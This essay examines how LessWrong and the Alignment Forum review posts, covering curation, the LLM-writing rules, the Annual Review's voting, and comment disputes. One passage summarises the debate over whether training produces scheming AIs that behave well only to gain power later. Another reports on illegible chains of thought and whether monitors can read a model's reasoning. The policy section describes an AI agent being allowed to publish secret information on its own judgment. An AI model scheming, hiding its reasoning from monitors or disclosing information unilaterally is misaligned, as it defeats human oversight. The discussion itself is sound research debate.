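LessWrong's moderators curate an average of three posts a week. They choose only from the Frontpage, and pick posts they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. A curated post gets a star and a place near the top of the homepage, and the moderators email it to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 addresses, and typically over half of the recipients, or more than 15,000, opened the email.

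The list of criteria doesn't include correctness, except so far as "insightful" implies it. A dispute over whether a curated post was correct arose in March 2026 in the comments under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a post announcing new rules on text from large language models (LLMs). A commenter who had doubts about research done with LLMs asked why a post on solar storms was still curated. A moderator defended the choice and thought people had talked themselves into seeing major errors. Another user then pointed out that Jeffrey Heninger had shown the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator hadn't seen this report and, on reflection, tentatively agreed that the post had more errors than they would have wanted. They thought its main thesis survived, but were no longer sure they endorsed the curation.

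Readers found a problem that the moderators had missed, and a moderator reconsidered in public, which is how post-publication review should work. But the expert got involved only after the email had gone out, whereas a journal would have tried to find a plasma physicist before publishing.

### Machine-written text

LessWrong adopted its first detailed rules on LLM writing in 2025, as submissions that looked machine-written became more common. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could have a model's help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put unedited output in a labeled collapsible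 section.

The policy also let AI agents contribute to a post if a human worked on it seriously, vouched for it and was its primary author. The one exception was an agent that had information not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. It could post alone, even if someone preferred to keep the information secret. This part of the policy stayed in force when the rest changed.

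In practice the style rule amounted to a ban on LLM writing, and the moderators admitted enforcing it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. The March 2026 rules replaced it with a labelling requirement. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a special block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. It excludes light editing, computer code, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help and put in their own words. The moderators wrote in a footnote that they would know substantial editing when they saw it.

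Enforcement also changed. Software scores each post for signs of LLM writing, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators extended this check to established users and said they would lower the threshold, but the announcement doesn't include the threshold or the software's error rate.

### The argument from testimony

The moderators based the new rules largely on an essay called "LLM-generated text is not testimony". According to the essay, people care about the thinking behind each other's words and want to engage with it. The essay argues that LLM text, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it, so it can't serve the same purpose and nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

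The second step is the controversial one, and some commenters rejected it. The moderator who announced the rules thought the conclusion held without it, because it is enough that the text came from someone other than the named author. On this view, plagiarism misleads readers about what the author believes as well as stealing credit. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of some claim may learn that the author didn't write the sentence and isn't that confident. Editing by a model can cause the same problem, because models add qualifications and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors often fail to notice.

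This version of the argument is stronger, and it matters particularly for research posts because a reader who can't rerun an experiment relies on the author's account of what happened and how surprising it was. Another moderator instead emphasized an author's implied promise that each statement is worth the reader's time.

Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini model with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the output. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as LLM output, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and its companion agenda. He expected readers to take such a label as a sign that they could ignore the text. Rather than label them, he said, he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog. He suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a piece as much as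 if they had written it themselves.

A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust authors to apply it. New users made such declarations every day above text that was plainly slop, and users with high karma also misjudged their own work, though less often. Authors who had used a model heavily could ask the team to check a post before publication. The moderator conceded the point about dictation, because nobody had been thinking of transcription when they wrote the rules. Light editing afterwards needed no label, and suggestions about the order of sections were also fine. A label became necessary somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

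Nanda's posts had also scored 0.0 on the site's detector, which reassured the moderators. But Nanda said the LLM assistance had been substantial, so a score of zero can't mean that no model was involved. The detector responds to how a text sounds, whereas the argument from testimony concerns whether a person believes it. A careful author can therefore pass the detector with text they barely read. It can also flag text that an author would defend line by line, if their natural style resembles a model's. Style is also becoming a less reliable clue. A moderator wrote in 2025 that LLM submissions had become much harder to spot within a month or two, and expected the team to lose its ability to recognise them before long.

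Other users objected to the labels themselves. Someone who works through a draft with a model, sentence by sentence, can't divide it into human and machine blocks. The moderators told one such author to put the whole passage in a block marked "LLM+Human", and said they were considering finer distinctions. Several readers didn't notice the blocks, which differ from the surrounding text mainly in typeface. The moderators made the labels subtle because they feared that conspicuous ones would discourage authors from using them. One person who follows the site through a feed reader reported that the label markup didn't show up there, so people reading that way can encounter unlabelled machine-written paragraphs.

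The rules also don't address whether a model supplied the facts, which was one commenter's main concern. An author may take a claim from an LLM, restate it in their own words and publish it without a label. Another user replied that this was ordinary bad research, no different from trusting a poor website. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the first commenter thought many authors overestimate how reliable their models are, and suggested flagging any fact from an LLM that the author had not independently checked. The moderators have not adopted that rule, so readers and commenters are left to find such errors.

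## Comments and reply posts as review

Moderators and voters decide how many people see a post, but neither group has to check whether its argument works. Readers do this voluntarily, in comments or reply posts. Since no one assigns the work, there is no way to know in advance which posts will be checked.

### How comments differ from referee reports

Reviewers on the forums choose which posts to review, instead of being picked by an editor as journal referees are. This draws in people who care about the subject, sometimes including the researcher whose work the post criticizes, and they may notice things that two or three referees would miss. It also leaves gaps in the review, because ten people can argue about one provocative paragraph while nobody looks at the code.

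Referees usually stay anonymous and send their reports in private, often months after submission, so a mistaken report can get a paper rejected without any outsider knowing. Forum commenters sign with an account name and can answer within hours. Their objections and the author's replies are public, so other readers can also correct a bad objection.

Commenters can't stop a post from being published. An editor can hold back a paper until its authors fix a mistake, but a forum author can fix it, argue about it or ignore it. The post is public in any case, and people who skip the comments may not learn that anyone objected.

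The effect on politeness is harder to predict. People may be more careful about insults when their colleagues can see who wrote them. But alignment is a small field, and a junior researcher may hesitate to tell a senior one in public that their proof is wrong, whereas an anonymous referee could say so without being identified.

### A dispute about counting arguments

A thread that began in February 2024 shows how commenters handle a conceptual argument. It was about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it plans to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written a long report on scheming, and one argument he examined is that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. An AI needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, while a schemer can have almost any long-term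 goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody based on a neural network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set contained only 992 problems. Among the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If counting were a good guide, the network should therefore have overfitted, solving its training problems but failing on new ones. In practice, networks trained this way learn to solve new problems.

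Belrose and Pope objected that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives all possible outcomes equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. Someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" can give any event a 50% chance. Without the principle, they saw very little reason to expect scheming, and put the chance of it emerging spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

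They also published the post on the EA Forum, where Matthew Barnett raised the first objection in less than two hours. He agreed that the counting argument was weak, but thought that "no evidence" overstated the case and that 0.1% was far too confident given how little anyone knows about future systems. He also thought the post had rebutted only one argument for scheming. Developers might, he said, accidentally reward an AI for deceiving them. Nora Belrose answered 12 minutes later. She thought "no evidence" was fine when the amount is negligible, and called the complaint an isolated demand for rigour, a standard that the critic doesn't apply elsewhere. Barnett replied that he had criticised the phrase many times before. Another user, Linch, searched the EA Forum and found the phrase in the titles of only two posts, this one and another by Pope.

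Carlsmith replied at length the same day. He welcomed the criticism, but denied that the post covered all the main arguments for scheming, since his report discussed two others that depend on the path training takes. He also preferred a looser version of the counting argument, which he called "hazy". In his example, a man named Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, gives them little reason to change their estimate about the restaurant. Carlsmith thought it would similarly have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tried training large networks, and that this worry proving wrong doesn't show that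 schemers are unlikely.

Carlsmith accepted that if training methods actively disfavour schemers, the counting argument hardly matters, and he urged the authors to develop that case. They had offered a few reasons for believing it, such as a known tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and promised a later post. Carlsmith's advice was probably the most useful in the thread, because experiments could help settle whether training disfavours schemers.

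Belrose wrote that she had no time to answer every point. She had answered some of them when Carlsmith raised them on a draft, and she suggested that the two talk in person and report their conclusions. A referee's objections are also private, but an editor makes sure that the authors answer them. Here an important part of the exchange moved into private, and nobody was responsible for making it public.

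#### Counting functions or counting programs

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had a more technical objection. Summarising it on the EA Forum, he said that Belrose and Pope had made a "subtle but basic mathematical mistake" that invalidates their whole argument. He accepted that networks generalise to new problems, but thought that they had counted the wrong things.

They had counted functions, which are complete tables of which answer goes with which problem. But training selects a network's internal settings, and many different settings can produce the same function. Hubinger made the point with computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, a rule for addition takes up 20 bits, and a list of the training problems and their answers takes up 60.

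- After the rule for addition, 80 bits are left over. They can take any value without affecting the answers, like comments in a piece of code, so 2^80 programs add correctly.
- After the list, 40 bits are left over to determine the answers to new problems. At most 2^40 programs work this way.

Only one function is addition, while as many as 2^40 functions may match the list but differ from addition on other inputs. But programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. Someone who counts programs rather than functions should therefore expect the network to generalise, so the parody no longer shows that counting fails.

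This is a good reply to the parody, but it doesn't establish that schemers are likely. That depends on whether schemers take fewer bits to specify than non-schemers, and on how closely real training resembles choosing a random program. A schemer's goal may be simpler, but a schemer also has to reason about when to behave well, and Carlsmith thought this extra reasoning mattered more.

Belrose rejected the comparison. Hubinger's framework came from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that weights programs by their length and cannot be run on any physical computer. Belrose saw no reason to expect its results to apply to neural networks, and thought an obviously wrong formalism was worse than none. Hubinger answered that he was using it only to expose a mistake in the reasoning, and admitted that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in real networks.

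Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, defended the authors. He pointed to a talk in which Hubinger had compared the number of possible models of different kinds and found essentially only one that was aligned in the fullest sense. To Turner, that sounded like counting functions, since many different settings would produce that one model. Hubinger said he had always meant counting programs or settings, and agreed that counting functions wouldn't work. Ryan Greenblatt said he had told the authors this about Hubinger's argument before they published. Belrose replied that counting functions was the most natural reading, and that the other versions were even weaker.

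Hubinger and Turner agreed on a point of mathematics but disagreed about whether anyone had ever made the mistake. The thread was useful because readers can now distinguish two arguments that had both been called the "counting argument". It was also frustrating, because Turner asked for links to a careful written version of the valid argument and Hubinger could offer only a short formulation in his comment and some related work. Hubinger said he was busy with experiments.

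#### What the authors conceded

The authors conceded very little. In her exchange with Barnett, Belrose said they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Some readers had taken that denial from a long section of the post arguing that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. In the LessWrong thread, she granted that a sufficiently wide network could learn to scheme, but maintained that training is strongly biased against it. She also granted that scheming might follow if one assumed Solomonoff's framework, but took this as a reason to reject the framework.

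The 0.1% figure also caused confusion. In one comment Belrose described it as the chance that spontaneous scheming would end the world, a much weaker claim than the one in the post. A reader complained and asked for a prominent correction. Quintin Pope replied that his own estimate for spontaneous scheming of any kind was below 0.1%, and that Belrose had probably misspoken. She then confirmed that she hardly expected it to happen at all. The reader, who had also misstated her position, called their own complaint "strident", accepted the downvotes and wrote a corrected version.

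When someone asked for large changes to the post, Belrose replied that she would write it differently if she started again, but that major edits weren't worth her time and she preferred to work on follow-up posts. The title and figure stayed the same. A journal author who gave an editor that answer would probably have to submit the paper elsewhere.

The exchange was sharper than most referee reports. Hubinger began by saying that the authors couldn't have described his position in terms he would accept, and he later compared their reasoning to an essay denying that 0.999... equals 1. Turner called the first remark indignant and asked him to withdraw the second. Hubinger said he was happy to apologise if he had misinterpreted anyone, but he stood by his criticism. Signing their names let the participants answer each other and sometimes back down.

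#### After the first week

Comment threads stay open, so readers can add evidence that didn't exist when the author wrote the post. On one post, an early commenter argued that an AI that plans ahead can end up behaving very differently from anything in its training data. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a reader came back to say that the comment now looked more correct. Threads also aren't edited for relevance, and several users then discussed how to make a model write a six-line poem about a haircut in which every word begins with "s".

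People who found the post later didn't always see the objections. In October 2024, a moderator curated *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the EA Forum, writing that it had been a turning point in his thinking. He praised the parody without mentioning Hubinger's objection to it, which had been in the same thread since 1 March. The EA Forum's automatic summary, also in the thread, listed the post's conclusions but none of the objections.

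On LessWrong, the dispute resumed when readers reviewed the post long after publication. One reviewer disliked much of it but proposed a vote of +9 because they considered the comparison with overfitting so important. Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. He argued that a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and that random bits filling the blank will almost certainly produce a bad goal. The reviewer then lowered the vote to +1.

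Even so, the reviewer wasn't fully persuaded. They argued that if training generally didn't produce what people want, image classifiers and language assistants shouldn't work either. They also cited an experiment in which an AI was supposed to learn to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed the problem, although countless other wrong rules would still have fitted the training data. This is good evidence that small changes to the data can help, but weaker evidence about an AI that knows it is in training, which was the case Byrnes had in mind.

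*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) took up the argument again and linked to both Belrose and Pope's post and Turner's essay. By then the LessWrong thread had 188 comments but no editor's summary or verdict, so anyone who wanted to know how well the original post had withstood criticism had to read most of the thread. One later reviewer found the discussion more important than the post itself, which seems fair, but few readers will spend an evening reading it.

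### When a post corrected a conference paper

Some replies involve new experiments. One example from 2023 began with a peer-reviewed paper, *Emergent World Representations*. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves, though nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board. The team wanted to know whether it kept track of the pieces internally.

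The team used probes, a type of classifier, to look for a representation of the board inside the model. For each square, a probe had to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted signals, did badly, but more flexible, non-linear probes succeeded. When the team altered the representation these probes had found, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was evidently using it. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

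This result mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability methods assume that models store concepts linearly, so that a researcher can find a concept as a direction in the model's activity and strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting that direction. A clear counterexample would have cast doubt on those methods.

Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reported that linear probes could read the board after all if they classified pieces as "my colour" or "the opponent's colour". This is a natural way for the model to track the pieces because it has to predict moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is.

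The original linear probes would fail on such a model. Let s be +1 if the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black exactly when s × t = +1. A linear probe that reads s and t computes a score of the form a·s + b·t + c, and no choice of a, b and c makes that score positive for all black pieces and negative for all white ones.

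The two black cases are s = t = +1 and s = t = −1. Their scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores of the two white cases, where s and t have opposite signs, also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both conditions. A non-linear probe can separate the cases by multiplying s by t. The complexity that Li and colleagues found could therefore come from the question they asked, even though they reported their results accurately.

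Nanda opened his post with an epistemic status, explaining that the core results had taken about 20 hours and the write-up much longer. He was confident in the main results but expected errors in the finer details. He also thanked Kenneth Li for releasing the model, data and code, which made the project possible.

The conference's reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing this, because a referee would have needed twenty hours and the idea of relabelling the colours. The forum's advantage was that someone with the right idea could test it and publish at once, without waiting for an editor's invitation. Readers also contributed, more as colleagues than as referees. One commenter under *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* proposed freezing the part of a model that tracks the board and training extra layers on top to play well, which might make its strategy easier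 to study.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then developed the finding into a paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which they made public in September and presented in December at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Nanda had thanked Martin Wattenberg, among others, for comments on the post. The paper showed that simple vector arithmetic on the model's internal activity could control its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, which shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it.

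A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), supported the result. It credited Nanda's post with pointing out the possible linear encoding, then tested it by intervening at each layer of the model, which changed the predicted moves at some layers. In deeper models, the board also generally became easier to decode linearly with each layer. Nanda's post raised the right question, but much of the evidence for its answer came from this later work.

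### Rerunning an experiment

Readers still check experiments this way. A more recent case concerned chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Researchers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading this reasoning, which works only if people can understand it. Jozdien (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that several, including R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS listed the paper in its 2025 programme.

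Jozdien and another forum user discussed the work in a comment thread, and the other user then ran the R1 experiment again. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* used Jozdien's own code and the same test, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA. The only change was the company that hosted the model. Jozdien's published results had come from R1 running on a service called Targon, and the rerun used one called Novita. The illegibility scores fell sharply:

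| | Original paper | Rerun with Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| High scores | 29.4% of examples above 7 | no examples above 5 |

Hosts often round a model's internal numbers to save memory, which can change its output. But as far as the second user could tell, both companies had used the same eight-bit format, so rounding did not seem to explain the difference. The note also argued against the suspicion that Novita's version was simply worse.

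The rerun strongly suggests that much of the strange text in the R1 results came from how one company ran the model. This is a serious problem for the paper, because Jozdien had taken R1's output as evidence of what reinforcement learning (training by reward) does to a model's reasoning. The rerun doesn't show that R1 always writes clearly, and it didn't test the other 13 models. Jozdien had also found that accuracy dropped heavily when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning. That result would need to be tested separately for R1 on another host.

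In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a third user reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 results and linked to their own post about it. This makes a one-off mistake in the rerun less likely. A referee who read only the manuscript could hardly have found the problem, because a table of scores doesn't show that the scores would differ on another host. The check required someone willing to pay for the model's output and run the code and, as with Othello, an author who had shared that code.

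Someone who finds the paper through the conference's website may never see the rerun, because the correction is in a separate post that the author or the conference would have to link to. Comments under the original forum post are more likely to be seen because they are on the same page as the post.

### Posts that nobody answers, and a pilot for deliberate review

Both of these checks happened because one particular person became curious. If nobody comments on a post, an outsider can't tell whether readers found it convincing, found it boring or didn't finish it. Long mathematical posts may need the most checking but attract the fewest people able to do it. A referee's approval at least means that somebody agreed to read the paper, while neither a lack of comments nor high karma shows that about a post.

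In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, three of the forum's users, Shimi, Collman and Perret, reviewed posts to supply the missing attention and to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. They chose the posts for their first two reviews partly by asking people what they wanted to see reviewed. They committed to reading posts closely, but they published their reviews openly, after the posts were already public, and could not reject them.

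Their approach could hurt authors in a way that ordinary comments mostly avoid. One reader asked whether they got authors' permission and made it easy for them to decline. The reader thought that academic reviews are usually private for good reasons and that a prominent negative review could be painful. Some accomplished researchers already avoided posting because they feared for their reputations, and on a forum an author's friends would read the review.

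One reviewer disagreed that peer review should be private, arguing that anyone who publishes research on an open forum, where other researchers are expected to respond, should value a thoughtful review. The reviewer did agree that the team should make a habit of notifying authors before publishing a review. The reader still wanted the team to ask permission, because people use the forums to share unpolished ideas and might stop if a formal review could follow without warning.

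The reader had a point about rough drafts, since an author who posts a half-finished idea for colleagues' reactions hasn't asked for the treatment a finished paper gets. But if authors can refuse review, reviewers will mostly cover work that its authors expect to hold up, and may miss the posts that most need checking. A reasonable compromise would be to let authors mark a post as a rough draft when they publish it, and to review unmarked posts after notifying their authors. Readers could then take the label into account, and authors couldn't opt out after learning that a reviewer had found a problem.

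A review scheme needs more than willing reviewers. In the discussion under *Review AI alignment posts*, one participant, who doubted that forum commenters were good at engaging with technical details, said that the scheme's value would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent, what incentives they had and what happened after they finished. Later venues have tried to address some of these concerns by paying reviewers and matching them to papers. The pilot made three named people responsible for the reviews, but authors could still ignore them, as they could any other commenter.

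## The LessWrong Annual Review

Readers argue about most posts in the week they appear, before anyone can know whether the ideas will hold up. Every winter, LessWrong asks its users to nominate the best posts that are one to two years old, review them and vote. LessWrong describes this Annual Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process".

The site has held seven rounds, one for each year of posts from 2018 to 2024. The first opened on 21 November 2019, and the latest results came out on 7 February 2026. Every round since the first has opened in the first five days of December, so the round on 2025 posts should open in December 2026.

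### Why the site reviews old posts

In the discussion under *Voting phase of 2018 LW review*, one of the organisers complained that LessWrong, like much of the internet, depends on people who are slightly bored at work. These readers upvote what is exciting and comment on what is controversial, which gives authors a reason to write exciting or controversial posts. The organisers hoped that a later vote would draw on users' accumulated taste instead. The following year, *The LessWrong 2019 Review* added the aim of building a canon of the most important insights developed on the site.

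Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team who has run several rounds of the review, gave the fullest list of its purposes in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. A list of the best posts helps new readers catch up, and the chance of being on it gives authors a reason to write posts that last. Raemon cared most about the two months people spend rereading old posts and arguing about how the ideas fit together. Raemon also admitted to wondering every November whether the review was worth doing, since a single week of voting would also produce a list.

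The team gave a blunter reason for the review when it opened the round on 2024 posts. It said that every serious field has some way of catching its own nonsense, but LessWrong can seldom use experiments for this. Even in machine learning, where experiments are fairly easy to run, a result may reveal little about the question that motivated it, such as whether AI will kill everyone. The team wanted users to at least check whether the ideas that once excited them still made sense.

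The organisers ask reviewers about a post's correctness, including whether its claims are accurate, how the reviewer knows, and whether anyone could test part of the argument. They also ask how the post changed the reviewer's thinking or actions. Reviewers can answer any or none of these questions.

### From nomination to the final vote

A round has three phases:

1. Nomination lasts two weeks. Users vote on any post from the year under review, and a post needs two positive votes to go further.
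2. Discussion lasts four weeks. Users write reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. The final vote lasts two weeks. The voting page makes users at least skim a post's reviews before they settle on a vote.

Anyone can write a review, but only people who registered before the year under review can vote. The organisers ask busy users to spend about 30 minutes nominating posts, write a few short reviews and vote on at least six posts. The moderators rely heavily on the result when choosing posts for the "Best of LessWrong" collection, but they reserve some editorial judgement. In recent rounds they have added 50 posts a year.

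Under these rules, someone who writes a critical review of a post with no other reviews puts it on the final ballot, which they probably don't want. One user noted that a critic could wait until someone else had posted a positive review, but called this annoying to organise. The user proposed letting people flag a review as critical, so that it wouldn't count towards the threshold. An organiser acknowledged that any review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

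In the comments under *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, two organisers disagreed about whether votes against a post should help it through the nomination phase. One expected users to vote against only 10 to 20 of roughly 4,500 posts, and thought those posts were at least 30 times as likely as an average post to deserve a review. They argued that if every voter thought *Simulators*, an influential post about language models, was bad, it would be terrible not to review it. The other replied that lots of posts are bad and reviewers can't cover them all. The next year's rules still required two positive votes. A post that shaped the field and then lost all its supporters would therefore not be reviewed, although reviewing it might teach readers more than reviewing another winner.

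Another user wanted an "anti-review" to find once-popular posts that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. An organiser answered that anyone could find these by comparing the most upvoted posts with the Review's results. But that comparison could also turn up posts that lost popularity because everyone had absorbed their point.

### The arithmetic of a ballot

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength n costs n(n + 1)/2 points, because the first unit of strength costs 1 point, the second costs 2, and so on up to n. The organisers quote prices for three strengths, and the formula fits all of them:

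| Strength | Suggested meaning | Cost | Votes that 500 points can buy | Their total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | Quite important | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | Crucial intellectual progress | 45 | 11 | 99 |

The organisers call this quadratic voting, and the number of points a vote takes grows roughly with the square of its strength. In the textbook version, a vote of strength n takes exactly n² points, so a vote of 9 would take 81. Both versions discourage people from giving their favourites the maximum and ignoring everything else, because stronger votes take disproportionately more points.

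Suppose a voter gives a 9 to five posts (225 points), a 4 to fifteen posts (150) and a 1 to thirty-five posts (35). The voter also gives a −4, which uses as many points as a 4, to two posts they think are badly overrated (20). The ballot uses 430 points, so every vote counts in full. If the voter then gives a 9 to three more posts, the total rises to 565. The site scales down ballots that use more than 500 points. The organisers don't state the exact rule, but if it multiplies every vote by 500/565, each 9 counts as about 8 and each 4 as about 3.5.

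Voters can get more out of their budget by voting against rivals as well as for favourites. Only the gaps between posts affect the ranking, so both kinds of vote help equally. Giving +1 to 250 posts uses 250 points and puts them one point ahead of the rest. Using the other 250 points to give −1 to 250 rivals widens the gap between the two groups to two points. Getting that gap with upvotes alone would take 750 points, because each favourite would need a +2. One user worried that people who come only for the AI posts and people who come only for the other posts would use this tactic against each other, and suggested ranking the two kinds separately. An organiser thought the tactic offered little advantage in practice, though it might explain why many posts in the review of 2022 posts had a few small negative votes.

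The site then weights each ballot by the voter's karma. For several years, a vote from someone with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as a vote from someone with less. Raemon disliked this cutoff, which gave a user with 1,000 karma as much influence as one who had been around far longer. In the review of 2023 posts, the team instead multiplied each ballot by the weight of the voter's strong vote on ordinary posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, most long-term users have a multiplier of about 8 or 9, and a few reach 14.

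On the current scale, a vote of 9 adds 81 (9 × 9) to a post's score if the voter has 10,000 karma, 54 if the voter has 1,000, and 9 if the voter is a newcomer with under 10. The change removed the sharp jump in vote weight, but it also doubled a 1,000-karma user's advantage over that newcomer, from 3:1 to 6:1. Raemon had announced a less steep scale, in which weight reached 2 at 1,000 karma and 4 at 4,000.

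### How many people take part

LessWrong users published 4,826 posts in 2024. In the annual review of those posts, 671 (13.9%) received a nomination, and 196 (4.1%) ended with at least one review and a positive vote total. The site displays 50 (1.0%) of the year's posts. The review had 94 reviewers and 363 voters.

The organisers have published different figures for different rounds. *2018 review voting results* and *2019 Review* give figures for the first two rounds, and RobertM (2023) counted the nominations for 2021 and 2022 in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*.

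| Year of the posts | Posts published | Nominated | In the final vote | Reviewed, with a positive total | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | — | 75 | — | 59 |
| 2019 | — | — | 116 | — | 88 |
| 2021 | about 4,250 | 291 | — | — | — |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 339 | 168 | 161 | — |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | — | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | — | 196 | 363 |

The jump in nominations between 2022 and 2023 is probably smaller than it looks. During the discussion phase of the round on 2023 posts, one user counted 392 nominated posts on the site's list, but the final count was 662. The final count may include posts that had only one positive vote and so never qualified for discussion. The number of voters did grow, partly because the rules changed. In the first round, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 who qualified did so.

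Most voters vote on only a few posts. In the latest round, 135 of the 363 voters (37%) cast at least six votes, as the organisers had asked. The other 228 voted on at most five of the nearly 200 posts. A post's rank therefore depends heavily on a much smaller group who vote widely. Some of the others may have voted mainly to support a favourite.

Reviews are scarce too. The first round produced 120 reviews for 75 posts, or 1.6 per post, and the round on 2022 posts produced 227 for 168, or about 1.4. A journal usually wants two or three reports on each paper, and doesn't accept two lines explaining why a referee liked it. Some of the Review's reviews also come from the post's own author. The organisers encourage this, and it can be useful, as when Nanda returned to his post on grokking, but it is a different kind of check from a stranger looking for mistakes.

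### How the choice of voters changes the result

The round on 2020 posts shows most clearly how much the result can depend on who votes. The organisers published separate results for all voters and for those with at least 1,000 karma. Voters overall ranked microCOVID, a calculator of the risk of catching Covid, far ahead of everything else. High-karma voters preferred a draft report on AI timelines, an attempt to forecast when very powerful AI will arrive. The draft report won by a wide margin among Alignment Forum voters.

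An organiser and a commenter tried to combine the two results. If A is a post's score from all voters and H is its score from high-karma voters, then A − H is its score from everyone else. Counting everyone else at half weight gives

H + (A − H)/2 = (A + H)/2,

which is simply the average of the two published scores. The Covid calculator came first on this measure, and it still did when the organiser gave high-karma votes three times the weight of the others. The organiser thought both winners should perhaps get extra prize money.

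The two groups agreed about most of the other top posts. Their top tens differed by only one post, because the posts in tenth and eleventh place swapped. So the weighting had little effect on which posts the site would honour, but it did change which one came first. Either choice for first place is reasonable, since the calculator helped people make decisions during the pandemic and the draft report mattered more to people planning AI research.

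Specialists' votes had also differed from other voters' in the first round. "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" is a technical post about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an unwanted optimiser with its own aims. The post moved into the top ten when an organiser counted only Alignment Forum users' votes.

Readers can no longer make these comparisons themselves. The results for 2023 posts consist of one ranking, and the organisers show each vote's strength before weighting so that nobody can identify a voter from their multiplier. This also prevents readers from seeing which posts rank where they do because of a few heavily weighted votes.

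The 2023 ranking reflects the electorate's broad interests. Carlsmith's report on whether AIs will scheme, which contains the counting argument that Belrose and Pope attacked, came 28th, just behind a guide to interior decorating for rationalists. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper that prompted much of the later work on sparse autoencoders, came 74th, outside the 50 posts displayed. Many voters had probably never read it, and few could have judged it, so its position is poor evidence of the quality of the research or even its importance to interpretability researchers.

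The Review should also show how well karma predicts readers' later opinions. The organisers offered a bounty for an analysis of the first round's data, and one participant in the discussion found that karma and Review votes correlated well, apart from three outliers at the top of the ranking. Another participant pointed out that some correlation was almost inevitable, because high-karma posts stay visible for longer, so more people read them, and people mostly vote for posts they have read. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that karma measures quality.

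### Books, prizes and prominence

LessWrong printed the winning posts from the first three rounds as sets of books. It sold many thousands of them, but the work took four or five months of staff time a year, and the books lost money once the team counted that time. One organiser guessed that another set would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in salaries. A colleague thought the true cost was closer to ten times as much, because the work would take people away from everything else they were doing. The team stopped after the 2020 volume. LessWrong now publishes the top posts with artwork on a web page and features them on its homepage.

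The organisers have also paid for good reviews. In the round on 2022 posts they awarded seven prizes of $200, six of $100 and eighteen of $50, a total of $2,900, although two winners had already been paid for their reviews and did not collect the prize. At least two prizes went to authors' reviews of their own posts.

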